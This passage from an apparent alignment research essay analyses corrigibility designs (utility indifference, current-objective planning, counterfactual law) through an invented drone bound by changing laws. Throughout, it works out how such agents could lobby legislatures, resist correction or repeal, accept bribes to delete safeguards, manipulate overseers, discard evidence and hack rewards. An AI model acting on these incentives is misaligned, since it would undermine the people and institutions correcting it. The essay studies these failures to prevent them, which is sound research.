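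In the earlier case, repeal brings the drone 8 through shorter flight paths but loses it 2 to faster rivals. After repeal, a drone that kept detouring would earn 4 − 2 = 2, and one that flew low would earn 10. The corrective reward is therefore 2 − 10 = −8, which leaves the drone with 2 after repeal, compared with 4 under the old rule. So the compensated drone has a motive to defend the rule, as it did when the designer cut only the route through the drone's own permissions. Under the licensing rule that shuts out its rival, R and R′ are identical, so the correction is zero and the drone keeps the whole gain.

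Holtman found a small-scale version of this when he let the factory agent press or disable its own button and varied the side effects on production. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced that step's output by 1%, but did one or the other when that raised output by 1%. He proposes building the button so that tampering with it uses up substantial resources. That works for hardware, but nobody can make every method of influencing a legislature use up substantial resources, and some of the drone's influence comes from its ordinary flights, with no extra resources needed. Holtman acknowledges in the revised version of his paper that an agent can meet all his formal requirements and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

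The designer could fix the formula by predicting V*(R, h) for a world in which the law had stayed the same. The drone would then have earned 4, the charge would be 6, and the drone would have no motive to defend the rule. But somebody would have to estimate what rivals and customers would have done in that world. The designer would also need a payment for every law that affects the company's business, whether or not it changes the drone's duties.

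### Who would keep the correction in place?

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent under their design would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. Before the law changes, the agent is also indifferent to how well it will do afterwards. Suppose a fault in the drone's software would let it earn only 7 after repeal. Because the formula uses the agent's own policy, the charge falls from 6 to 3, so the drone still ends up with 4 and has no reason to repair the fault in advance.

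Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′, π, h), so that the agent keeps a small stake in the future. If the designer subtracts 95% of it, the drone loses 5.5 on repeal and is left with 4.5. The campaign is then worth 0.25, which is less than the 1 the drone would spend on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the agent would probably still behave as in Theorem 17, but they don't prove it.

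Holtman instead bases the payment on what an undamaged agent would earn under the new reward function. The charge then stays at 6 even if the fault cuts the drone's earnings to 7, so repeal leaves the drone with 1. This gives the drone a reason to keep its software working. Holtman proves that his agent has an incentive to preserve its post-change objective as long as the change has some chance of happening. Soares and colleagues had concluded that a design of this kind gives the agent no such incentive. Holtman attributes their result partly to their model, which places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it.

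A large enough bribe can overcome the agent's incentive to keep its correction. Holtman let an outsider offer the factory agent extra petrol cars in return for deleting the correction. The agent refused a bribe of 4 but accepted one of 6, then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000. Holtman warns against making such penalties too large, because the agent might devote excessive resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and anyone could extract small favours by threatening to alter it.

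The drone's owner is a more likely culprit than an outsider with a bribe. Utility indifference removes the agent's motive but not the company's. The company still earns more after repeal, and the correction lowers its expected earnings by 2, so it has a reason to have its engineers remove the correction. Holtman notes a similar conflict of interest over who may press a stop button, since conduct that society objects to can be very profitable for an agent's owners.

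### When the payment depends on what happens

Carey and Everitt analyse a different version of the payment in a simple setting where the agent makes a decision, a human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent decides again. Here the payment is the agent's expected normal reward when no shutdown request comes, minus its expected shutdown reward when one does. As a result, the agent makes its first decision as if the request could not come.

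This kind of compensation is risky when bad outcomes cause the request. Soares and colleagues described an agent that gambles after building a mechanical arm that will press the shutdown button if it loses. The button stays unpressed only if the agent wins. In Holtman's simulation of this example, an agent with this kind of compensation bet a step's production double or nothing even with a 30% chance of winning.

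The legal counterpart is an accident that leads to legislation. Suppose flying faster adds 1 to the drone's reward but causes an accident with probability 0.1. Each accident subtracts 20 and leads the council to tighten the law. On average, flying faster changes the reward by 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1. But if the drone considers only cases where the law stays the same, it ignores accidents, because every accident changes the law. It then counts only the gain of 1 and flies faster. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation avoids this because the accident is part of the history h and still lowers the drone's reward. Their version of utility indifference is therefore the better one to adapt to the law.

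Carey and Everitt prove that the version they analyse leads to proper shutdown behaviour if several conditions hold. Whatever the agent does first, it must remain possible that the human will request shutdown and possible that they won't. Shutting down must do no harm. The agent's first decision must leave it able to obey, a condition that the drone without a kit comes close to breaking. The human must also be *vigilant*, which means requesting shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.

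Indifference does not ensure vigilance. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the agent gets extra reward directly from manipulating the human. It therefore manipulates them even though it has no interest in their decision, and the human sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they need. Causal indifference also fails in this example. The drone might publish misleading noise figures because they attract customers. If the figures also mislead the council, an indifferent drone has no reason to correct them.

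Carey and Everitt's alternative requires the agent to keep the human vigilant, to obey, and to make sure that shutting it down never does harm. They concede that applying it directly requires knowing what the human really values, and an agent with that knowledge could simply pursue those values. Applying it to legislation is harder still, because somebody would have to define when a whole council is well enough informed.

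### Newer designs for agents that accept correction

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses an imagined refusal instead of a correcting payment. The agent can refuse any update to its goal at no cost. Each time it chooses an action, it also chooses whether to accept updates, and its score is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts (i = 1), or Q(s, a₀) if it refuses (i = 0)

where s is the situation and Q(s, a₀) is the long-run reward the original goal would lead the agent to expect if it took the same action and refused updates. The small bonus δ makes accepting better than refusing. The agent maximises this score one action at a time, without regard to later scores, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the future.

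In Hudson's illustration, an agent walks towards a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. Pressing a button off the direct path would block such requests, but the agent is already free to refuse them, so it gains nothing from the detour. It therefore takes the direct path and, if a request comes, accepts it to get the bonus. Hudson also reports that, in experiments with language models, adding the idea to the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being shut down.

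The transformation handles repeal as well as the correcting payment does. A drone that refused the update would keep detouring and earn 4 whether or not the rule was repealed. Lobbying would reduce that to 3, so the drone doesn't lobby. It accepts the update for the bonus and flies low. But the transformation doesn't get the drone to buy the compliance kit. The kit is useless to a drone that imagines refusing the ban, so it again expects 9.5 with the kit and 10 without it, plus the bonus either way. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance, but the proof covers performance only up to the first update request, and the lack of a kit hurts performance after that.

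The transformation also depends on the agent being able to refuse without penalty. An engineer can build an agent that could refuse its own updates without penalty, but a drone that disobeyed a ban would face fines. If it expected fines and lawsuits of 3, as the AI henchman did, the ban would reduce its imagined earnings from 10 to 7. A campaign that cut the probability of the ban by 0.5 would then be worth 1.5, so the drone would spend 1 on it. To prevent this, the designer would need predictions about a world in which the authorities let this one drone break the law. Nobody has data on such a world, so the predictions would be hard to check.

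Hudson objects that Holtman's correction has problems when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. The objection is valid for Holtman's first design, which assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains. The improved design in his appendix drops that assumption, and Hudson's brief criticism doesn't cover that design.

Hudson summarises Thornley's 2025 proposal as an agent that compares only futures of the same length. Shutdown makes the future shorter, so the agent never weighs being shut down against continuing to run, and it won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent would treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. As it stands, the proposal would not reduce the drone's incentive to lobby, because the drone operates for just as long with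 the low-flight rule as without it.

A designer could adapt the idea so that the drone compares only futures with the same law. Lobbying would leave the drone worse off by 1 whether or not the rule stays in force, so it would not lobby. The kit would leave it better off by 2.5 if the ban comes and worse off by 0.5 if it doesn't. To decide about the kit, the drone would have to weigh the two cases by the probability of the ban, so the designer would again need a forecast that the drone's actions cannot affect.

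## Does it help to plan by the law now in force?

Utility indifference lets the agent's score change with the law and then cancels the change. A designer could instead keep the score from changing by using *current-objective planning*, in which the agent judges all future outcomes by the objective and constraints it has now. If the legislature repeals a rule next year, the agent will follow the new law then, but when it plans today, it doesn't count being allowed to do more as a benefit.

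The idea comes from work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. It may replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concluded that an agent will leave its utility function alone if it modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so.

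Everitt, Hutter and colleagues express the design as a small change to a formula. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the agent's reward function at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over all t after k,

so each future state counts for whatever the reward function of that day will say it is worth. A current-objective agent maximises

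Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

instead. It cannot influence Θ_k, because that reward function was already in place when the agent chose its action.

None of these works discusses legislation, but their design can be extended to a constraint set by law by replacing Θ_k with the law in force at time k. The drone then scores next year's flights by this year's law. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the work is worth 10 with low flight and 4 with detours, and that the drone subtracts 20 for work that relies on low flight if today's law forbids it. While the ban is in force, low flight scores 10 − 20 = −10, so the drone detours. The day after a repeal, the penalty no longer applies and the drone flies low.

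The drone's objective thus changes when the law is repealed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call such behaviour *time-inconsistent*, because the agent may later undo what it did earlier. How the drone acts towards the law depends on whether it takes this change into account when planning.

### Two ways of looking ahead

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the choice with a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the tile where its user stands, the user corrects the mistake. Two other tiles set the rewards for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on one of them switches that reward between −1 and +1.

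An ordinary agent steps on the tiles until both settings are +1 and then collects everything. A current-objective agent gains nothing by changing the settings, but if it foresees that the user's correction would make its later self collect diamonds, it still walks around the user and gathers the rocks its present reward function favours. If it instead plans as though its present self would make all later decisions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected on the way and gathers diamonds.

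Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call the agent that foresees the change *TI-considering*, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, and the agent that doesn't *TI-ignoring*. Below, they are the foresighted drone and the short-sighted drone. Both judge the future by today's law, but the foresighted drone expects its future self to follow the changed law, while the short-sighted drone expects its future self to keep following today's.

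| Drone | Leaves the law alone | Spends 1 to promote repeal | Spends 1 to make repeal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each flight by the law of the day | 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Foresighted, scores by today's law | 2.6 | −5.4 | 3 |
| Short-sighted, scores by today's law | 4 | 3 | 3 |

### The foresighted drone defends today's law

If the foresighted drone does nothing, the rule survives with probability 0.9 and the drone keeps detouring. With probability 0.1 the legislature repeals the rule and the drone will later fly low, which it now scores as a breach. Doing nothing is therefore worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = 2.6. If spending 1 on lobbying makes repeal impossible, the drone gets 4 − 1 = 3. So it lobbies against repeal, even though repeal would bring its company more business.

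A smaller penalty would not solve the problem. The drone obeys the rule today only if the penalty is greater than 6, because otherwise low flight would score at least as well as a detour. But with any penalty above 6, the drone also scores its later self's low flights as worse than detours. Any penalty that secures obedience therefore gives the drone a reason to oppose repeal, and a larger penalty gives it a stronger one. With a penalty of 20, the drone would give up as much as 1.4 in score to remove the 10% chance of repeal. With a penalty of 1,000, which is closer to how a designer would represent a strict constraint, it would give up as much as 99.4.

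If the designer left the penalty out of the forecast and only blocked unlawful flights on the day of the flight, the foresighted drone would count its later self's low flights at their full value of 10. It would therefore campaign for repeal, just as the original drone did.

The foresighted drone also resists new restrictions. Suppose low flight is lawful today and a ban has a 50% chance of passing. Under a ban, the drone's later self would make detours that today's law doesn't require, lowering the value of its flights from 10 to 4. If the drone does nothing, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it spends 1 to stop the ban, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it stops the ban. The original drone would do the same, but it would welcome a relaxation of the law, which the foresighted drone opposes.

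The agent also has ways to preserve the effect of a law without influencing lawmakers. If it expects the law to be repealed, it could sign a contract that commits the company to high-altitude routes for ten years, or sell the equipment needed for low flight. Either would be worth up to 1.4 to it, the same as stopping the repeal. The company would then be stuck with the old rule after everyone else was free of it.

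Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a general result behind this behaviour in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*: an agent that judges outcomes by its current utility function and correctly predicts the effects of changing itself will make only changes that leave its conduct optimal by that function. They present this mainly as good news, since a chess-playing agent would not reprogram itself to be satisfied with any move. But they also warn that the agent would resist correction if its designers had specified the utility function wrongly. Designers who use a legally indexed constraint plan for later correction even if they have made no mistake.

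A similar problem arises when people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he rates it at +100. A system that scores each moment by Bob's view at that moment converts him and keeps him converted, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. A system that scores everything by his initial view leaves him alone if he starts out as a sceptic, but keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he starts out as a believer, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in".

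They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find serious faults in all of them. The choice is easier for law, because legal systems have rules about which version of a statute governs which conduct. Bob's earlier self may have some claim to be heard about his later life, but a repealed flight rule normally has no authority over flights made after the repeal. An agent that locks in today's law is therefore defending rules that will not govern the conduct in question.

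The same problem could appear in systems that learn. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a practical version of current-objective planning for a common family of learning algorithms. When the agent has an experience whose reward differs from what it expected, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both using the agent's current estimate of long-run reward. If the copy with the new experience scores worse, the agent discards the experience.

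The method worked well in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In Opryshko and colleagues' version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, though the designers still prefer diamonds. Ordinary learning algorithms exploited such loopholes, while agents using the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of exploits, so that the agent starts with a reasonable idea of the task. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate is always within ε of the true value, the agent never accepts an experience that makes the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε.

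That guarantee assumes that the true objective stays the same. Suppose a drone learned about the law only through its rewards, and the legislature banned low flight. The first penalty would look like a corrupted signal. By the old estimate, a copy of the drone trained on the penalty would detour and score 4, while a copy trained without it would keep flying low and score 10. The drone would therefore discard the evidence of the ban and go on breaking the law. A designer who uses such a filter has to supply the law through a separate source that the filter cannot reject.

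### The short-sighted drone leaves the law alone

The short-sighted drone plans as if today's rule would stay in force and its present self would stay in control throughout. It expects to detour every day and earn 4. Lobbying for or against repeal would cost 1 and change nothing else in its forecast, leaving 3, so it does neither. If the legislature repeals the rule anyway, the drone reads the new law, replans and flies low. The company's expected earnings are 4.6, the same as with the compensated drone, and the designer doesn't have to calculate a payment for each change in the law.

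Some learning algorithms may produce this kind of short-sightedness without special effort. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced by another, for example because a supervisor intervenes. They proved that *Q-learning*, which values each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow it, learns to behave as if nobody intervened. Methods that select whichever policy earns the most reward take interventions into account, so they may favour policies that hide from the supervisor or disable the off-switch. The behaviour of Sarsa, another standard algorithm, depends on the version. One version learns from the next action that actually takes place and is sensitive to interventions, while the other learns from the action the agent would have chosen and ignores them.

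For the drone, the intervention could be software that replaces an unlawful low flight with a detour. A drone trained by Q-learning would plan as if its low flights went ahead. It would expect 10 whatever the law was and 9 if it campaigned, so it would have no motive to campaign. But this drone would ignore the law when planning, and only the software would make it comply. It would accept urgent deliveries that it could make on time only by flying low, and then arrive late. Langlois and Everitt also note that agents of this type don't learn to avoid damaging themselves, since they ignore how the damage affects what they can do later.

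Everitt, Filan and colleagues found the same weakness in theory. An agent that doesn't foresee how a modification will change its behavior is indifferent to the modification, so it may make a harmful one by accident. The short-sighted drone has no motive either to change the law or to avoid changing it. It will take a noisy route to save a minute even if the noise will provoke the council into a ban. It also has no reason to maintain its connection to the legal database, because it plans as if today's law will never go out of date, so someone else has to make sure that the updates arrive.

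### Three assumptions that the law does not meet

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state their results under three assumptions about the reward function:

- **It is private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- **It is uninformative.** Knowing the reward function doesn't help to predict what will happen next, once the present state and action are known.
- **It is state-based.** The score for a future moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on which reward function the agent will have by then.

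Everitt, Hutter and colleagues claim that, under all three assumptions, the foresighted agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). They also claim that the short-sighted agent has no reason to influence it at all, which requires only privacy and the state-based condition (Claim 3). They point out that the assumptions are easy to miss and that real failures can occur when they don't hold. For instance, an agent with a publicly visible reward function might change it to convince others that it will cooperate.

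A law is public, and other people react to it whether or not the drone exists. If the short-sighted drone holds only its own constraint fixed, its forecast still includes the rival's departure under the licensing rule, so it still gains 0.5 by campaigning for that rule. The drone might also seek a stricter rule for itself. If customers would trust delivery drones more under a tough noise limit, the drone could gain more business from the limit than it loses, much as a visible commitment to cooperate can attract partners.

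The designer could hold the law fixed for everybody in the drone's forecasts. The rival then never needs a licence, so a campaign for the licensing rule costs 1 and gains the drone nothing. This repair is fairly practical, because the company has plenty of data about how people behave under today's law. But people also react to laws they expect. The rival may sell its fleet as soon as the licensing bill looks likely to pass, and the drone would then gain from its campaign even though the law had not changed. To prevent this, the designer would also have to hold expectations about the law fixed, and these are much harder to separate from people's other beliefs.

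The law is also informative, as the council vote was in the depot example, so a foresighted drone could have a reason to bring about a vote as well as a reason to preserve the law. Claim 3 doesn't need this assumption, because the short-sighted agent plans as if its later self would never see the new law. The drawback is that if the vote is due next month, a short-sighted drone sees no reason to wait for the result before it opens the depot.

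The failure of the state-based condition is harder to notice. Under "Obey the law in force", what the drone must do in the future depends on the law at that time, so the designer must first replace the rule with "score all flights by the law of today, and read the law again tomorrow". Even then, today's rule may refer to matters that later law decides, as with the statute that turns private strips beside a railway into public land. If the modeller treats ownership as part of the state of the world, the law affects the state and is not private; if ownership is instead part of the law, the score depends on future law and is not state-based. The drone gains from the statute in both cases. The designer could in principle fix this by judging future ownership by today's property law while still recording ordinary sales and gifts, but would have to do something similar for every legal term in the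 constraint.

Court rulings raise a further difficulty that has no obvious counterpart in a computer's reward function. The design relies on the agent's present objective being settled when it acts, but a court that interprets a statute usually declares what the statute meant all along. If the company wins a test case next year, the ruling may imply that low flight was lawful today. A drone that defines today's law as whatever courts will eventually say it was can therefore influence its "present" constraint by litigating. Winning would raise its score for the coming year's flights from 4 to 10, so its motive to influence the law would return in full. To prevent this, the designer has to define the law of time k as the best reading of the statutes and cases available at time k. The drone must treat later rulings as new law, even where lawyers would call them clarifications.

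Claim 2 therefore holds only as a warning. A foresighted drone has a motive to preserve the law, which is contrary to the designer's aim. Because the law is neither private nor uninformative, the drone may also have other motives to influence it. Much more of Claim 3 holds. If the designer fixes the date of interpretation, the short-sighted drone gains nothing from changes in its own permissions, which was the original problem. It still gains from effects on rivals and on ownership unless the designer holds the law fixed for everyone in the drone's forecasts. Even then, it gains from effects on people's expectations.

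### Contracts under a law that is about to change

The short-sighted drone has no motive to influence the law, but it plans badly. Like the compensated drone, it doesn't buy the compliance kit, because under today's law the kit is just an expense. The foresighted drone buys the kit because it predicts that its later self will have to detour and will earn more on those detours with a larger battery. The foresight that leads an agent to prepare for a new law therefore also gives it a reason to fight that law.

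Long contracts can make the loss much larger than the price of a kit. Suppose a shop offers the company a five-year delivery contract at a fixed price. The contract earns 2 a year if the drone can fly low and loses 3 a year if it must detour. Low flight is lawful now, but there is a 90% chance of a ban starting in the second year. The short-sighted drone assumes it can fly low for all five years, so it values the contract at 10 and signs. The contract's expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (2 − 12) = −8.

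Other people can exploit this. A customer who has read the bill has good reason to offer such a contract, and a landowner could sell the drone's company a long lease on a low-altitude route shortly before the route becomes useless. The drone would also refuse contracts that depend on a likely repeal, leaving them to competitors. After each change in the law it would undo its own work, dismantling landing posts it had just built, like an agent in the gridworld that first pushes rocks into the goal area and later clears them away to make room for diamonds.

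The designer can reduce these losses by defining today's law to include enacted statutes and their starting dates. Low flight can then count as lawful until December and unlawful from January. The calendar date is part of the state of the world, so the score remains state-based. Once the legislature has passed the ban, the drone values the five-year contract at 2 − 12 = −10 and refuses it. It still has no motive to lobby, because its forecasts leave out any further change to the timetable.

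This doesn't help while the ban is only a bill, however likely it is to pass, or when a court changes the law without notice. The company could require a human to review every contract longer than a year, and approve or reject it using an ordinary forecast of the law. That person would see the coming ban and could avoid the bad contract, but would also see what the company would gain by stopping the ban.

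## Does it help to judge the agent by the law as it would have been without it?

A drone that plans around a forecast of next year's law has a reason to lobby only because the forecast includes the drone's own influence. If the drone could plan for a ban that is coming anyway but gained nothing from changes it caused, it could prepare for new laws without fighting them. A designer can try to achieve this by holding the drone to the *counterfactual law*, the law that would be in force if the drone had followed a fixed course of conduct called the *default policy*.

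*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change its instructions. If it must maximise the reward that the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write its own. If it must maximise the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on, nothing it writes makes any difference. A drone that obeys the law in force is like the second agent, except that it has to persuade a council to change the law.

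### The concert robot and its wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the idea to their concert robot, which gave out too many wristbands because it also sold the drinks. Half of the visitors are old enough to drink, and judging a visitor's age by looks is right two times in three. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one or ask for ID, which reduces its reward by 1. A human then checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

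If the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, half of them end up with one, and the human catches a mistake in 1 case in 300. If it gives everyone a wristband, the human catches a mistake in 1 case in 200, and everyone else buys a drink. The robot's expected reward per visitor is:

- for honest conduct, 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300
- for giving everyone a wristband, 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100

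Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its probability, given what the agent has seen so far, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The event X, "this visitor has a wristband", is riggable because the robot hands the wristbands out. They therefore replace it with Y, "this visitor would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID", and calculate

P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀), summed over all s,

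where s is a possible starting situation, h is what the robot has seen and done, and π₀ is the default policy. The robot's actions may help it find out which starting situation it is in, but they cannot change that situation or what the default policy would have led to.

An ID check always reveals a visitor's age, so Y means that the visitor is old enough. A robot whose drinks reward depends on Y gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are old enough. The default policy would do badly, with an expected reward of −1, but this doesn't matter because the robot never has to carry it out.

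Making an event unriggable does not always prevent manipulation. In an example from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns reward if its side loses. The probability of each reward function remains one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

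Something similar could happen with the low-flight rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that the council bans low flight in windy years, when it is dangerous, and allows it in calm ones. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and low flight is worth an extra 8 to the drone in a windy year and 4 in a calm one. If the drone could get the council to reverse the rule, low flight would still be lawful half the time, but the drone's average gain from it would rise from 2 to 4. The designer therefore needs a stronger property, which Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call *uninfluenceable*. The standard for judging the agent must depend only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. They show that the counterfactual construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

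### What the drone gains by campaigning now

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw the same design as a *twin network*, a causal influence diagram in which most nodes appear twice. One copy shows what actually happens, and the other shows what the agent predicts would have happened under a safe default policy. The agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ̃_t), summed over time,

where S_t is the actual state of the world and Θ̃_t is the reward function that would have been in place under the default policy. No arrow leads from the agent's actual decisions to Θ̃_t. In their world of rocks and diamonds, the default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function, so it collects diamonds.

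To apply this to the drone, the designer replaces Θ̃_t with the counterfactual law. Suppose that under the default policy, the drone stays in its depot and the low-flight rule disappears with probability 0.1, as in the running example. The drone's expected reward is then:

- without the campaign, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6
- with the campaign, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 3.6

The campaign may still get the rule repealed, but the drone would keep detouring after any repeal it had caused, so it doesn't campaign.

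Unlike the compensated drone and the short-sighted drone, this one also plans sensibly. If a ban is likely whatever the drone does, it buys the compliance kit and refuses the five-year contract that depends on flying low. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider this foresight the main advantage of uninfluenceable learning over short-sighted planning.

Their Claim 5 states that the only reason a counterfactual agent could have to influence its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one. The claim relies on the three assumptions that caused trouble for current-objective planning. They cause the same trouble here, since the drone would still gain 0.5 by campaigning for the licensing rule that shuts out its rival.

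### Bans that the drone provokes

The design also creates a serious new problem. Suppose low flight is lawful today and would stay lawful if the drone remained in its depot. The drone instead flies low over bedrooms at six in the morning, and with probability 0.5 the council responds with a ban. The ban doesn't exist under the default policy, so it isn't part of the counterfactual law. The drone expects 10 whether or not the council passes the ban, so if the ban passes, the drone keeps flying low in breach of the actual law.

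Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention this weakness in general terms, saying that a counterfactual agent may ignore an update that people would not have made under the default policy. Those updates matter most in law, since legislatures often regulate a technology because of what it has done. This drone disregards the laws that respond to its own conduct. Kolt and colleagues point out that existing laws were not designed for the decisions of billions of AI agents. Large numbers of agents might, for example, learn to evade rules against market manipulation that were meant for people. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legislatures may have to amend the law in response, but an agent held to the law of a world without AI agents would ignore every such amendment.

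In a similar example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. Left alone, he would keep this ambition but never pursue it. An assistant that judges its actions by the preferences he would have had without it therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. His later objections, like the council's objection to the drone, don't count because they would not have arisen if the AI had done nothing.

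Fines of 3 would not make the drone obey, and they would bring back its motive to lobby, as they did for the drone that could refuse updates. Cutting the probability of the ban from 0.5 to 0.1 would save it 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in expected fines, which is more than the 1 that the campaign costs.

The drone may even benefit from a ban on low flight. Suppose there are no fines, the ban would disappear with probability 0.6 under the default policy, and the drone can lower the actual probability to 0.1 by spending 0.5 on a campaign. In half of all cases, the ban then survives only because of the campaign. The drone still flies low in those cases, because the counterfactual law allows it, while its competitors make detours. If faster competitors would have cost it 2 in lost customers, the campaign gives it an expected net gain of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The drone therefore has an incentive to bring about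 laws that restrain everyone else, and it might provoke one more cheaply by flying noisily than by campaigning.

### Obeying whichever law is stricter

An obvious fix is to make the drone obey both laws, so that it flies low only if the actual and counterfactual laws both allow it. It then complies with the ban it provoked and still gains nothing from a repeal it campaigned for. The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones, ignoring fines. In the columns on the provoked ban, the campaign costs 1 and lowers the probability of the ban from 0.5 to 0.1.

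| Law the drone obeys | Repeal, no campaign | Repeal, campaign | Provoked ban, no campaign | Provoked ban, campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Counterfactual law | 4.6 | 3.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Stricter of the two | 4.6 | 3.6 | 7 | 8.4 |

The repaired drone has no reason to campaign for looser rules, but it does have one to campaign against new restrictions. It expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 without a campaign and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4 with one. This motive is narrower than the original drone's. If the ban were just as likely under the default policy, stopping it would gain the repaired drone nothing, since the counterfactual ban would still apply. The repaired drone therefore lobbies only against laws passed in response to its own conduct, which are the laws a town would use to control a troublesome drone.

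The same motive can also lead the drone to become less of a nuisance. If quieter rotors cost 1 and cut the probability of a ban to 0.1, they too raise the drone's expected reward to 8.4. The drone that obeys only the counterfactual law would never buy them. The designer would like the drone to avoid a ban by being less of a nuisance, not by lobbying the council, but the stricter-of-two rule rewards both equally. Compensating the drone for the ban would remove its reason to lobby and also its reason to buy the rotors.

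An even more cautious rule would remove all motive to influence the law. For people whose preferences change, Carroll and colleagues propose that a system act only in ways that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. They concede that in many settings only doing nothing would qualify. A drone that obeyed the strictest law its conduct could bring about would gain nothing by influencing the council. But it would have to detour from the start and earn 4, even though nobody had banned low flight.

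### What should the drone have done instead?

All these results depend on which default policy the designer chooses. The drone could be absent, it could sit idle in its depot, or a human operator could do its job. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define inaction as a policy of doing nothing at every step, but note that other researchers have defined it as never having deployed the agent.

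The agent's absence is hard to define. If the company had never bought the drone, another firm's drones might have taken over the deliveries and provoked the same ban. And when many copies of the agent are flying, removing one hardly changes the noise.

Doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline either, since it can have effects of its own. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless by comparison. Now suppose the drone delivers most of a remote town's medicines. If it stayed in its depot, the council might quickly relax the low-flight rule to attract other carriers. The drone would then treat low flight as permitted, even though the emergency that would have relaxed the rule never happened.

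A human operator who flies the same routes would provoke the same ban with the same probability, so the counterfactual law would include it. That removes most of the worst problem. But a human-run company might also lobby, and if the default policy includes the campaign for repeal, the drone assumes a 0.6 probability of repeal, while the actual probability without a campaign is still 0.1. It expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 without spending anything, and in half of all cases it flies low while the rule against it is still in force. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify an operator who makes the usual amount of noise but never talks to the council, and decide whether answering the council's questions counts as talking to it.

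Even a good default policy becomes a worse guide over time. If the actual and counterfactual laws on low flight have, say, a 10% chance of diverging each year, and never converge again once they do, the probability that they still agree after ten years is only about 35%. By then, the counterfactual law would be the law of a town with different businesses and complaints, and perhaps a different council.

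*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses this drift in agents that are penalised when the world departs from what it would have been without them. Such an agent might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour, which they call *offsetting*, in a simulation with a vase on a conveyor belt. Penalising the drone for every difference between the actual law and the law as it would have been without the drone could lead to offsetting too. If the drone's good safety record persuaded the council to relax the rule, the drone would have a reason to campaign to restore it.

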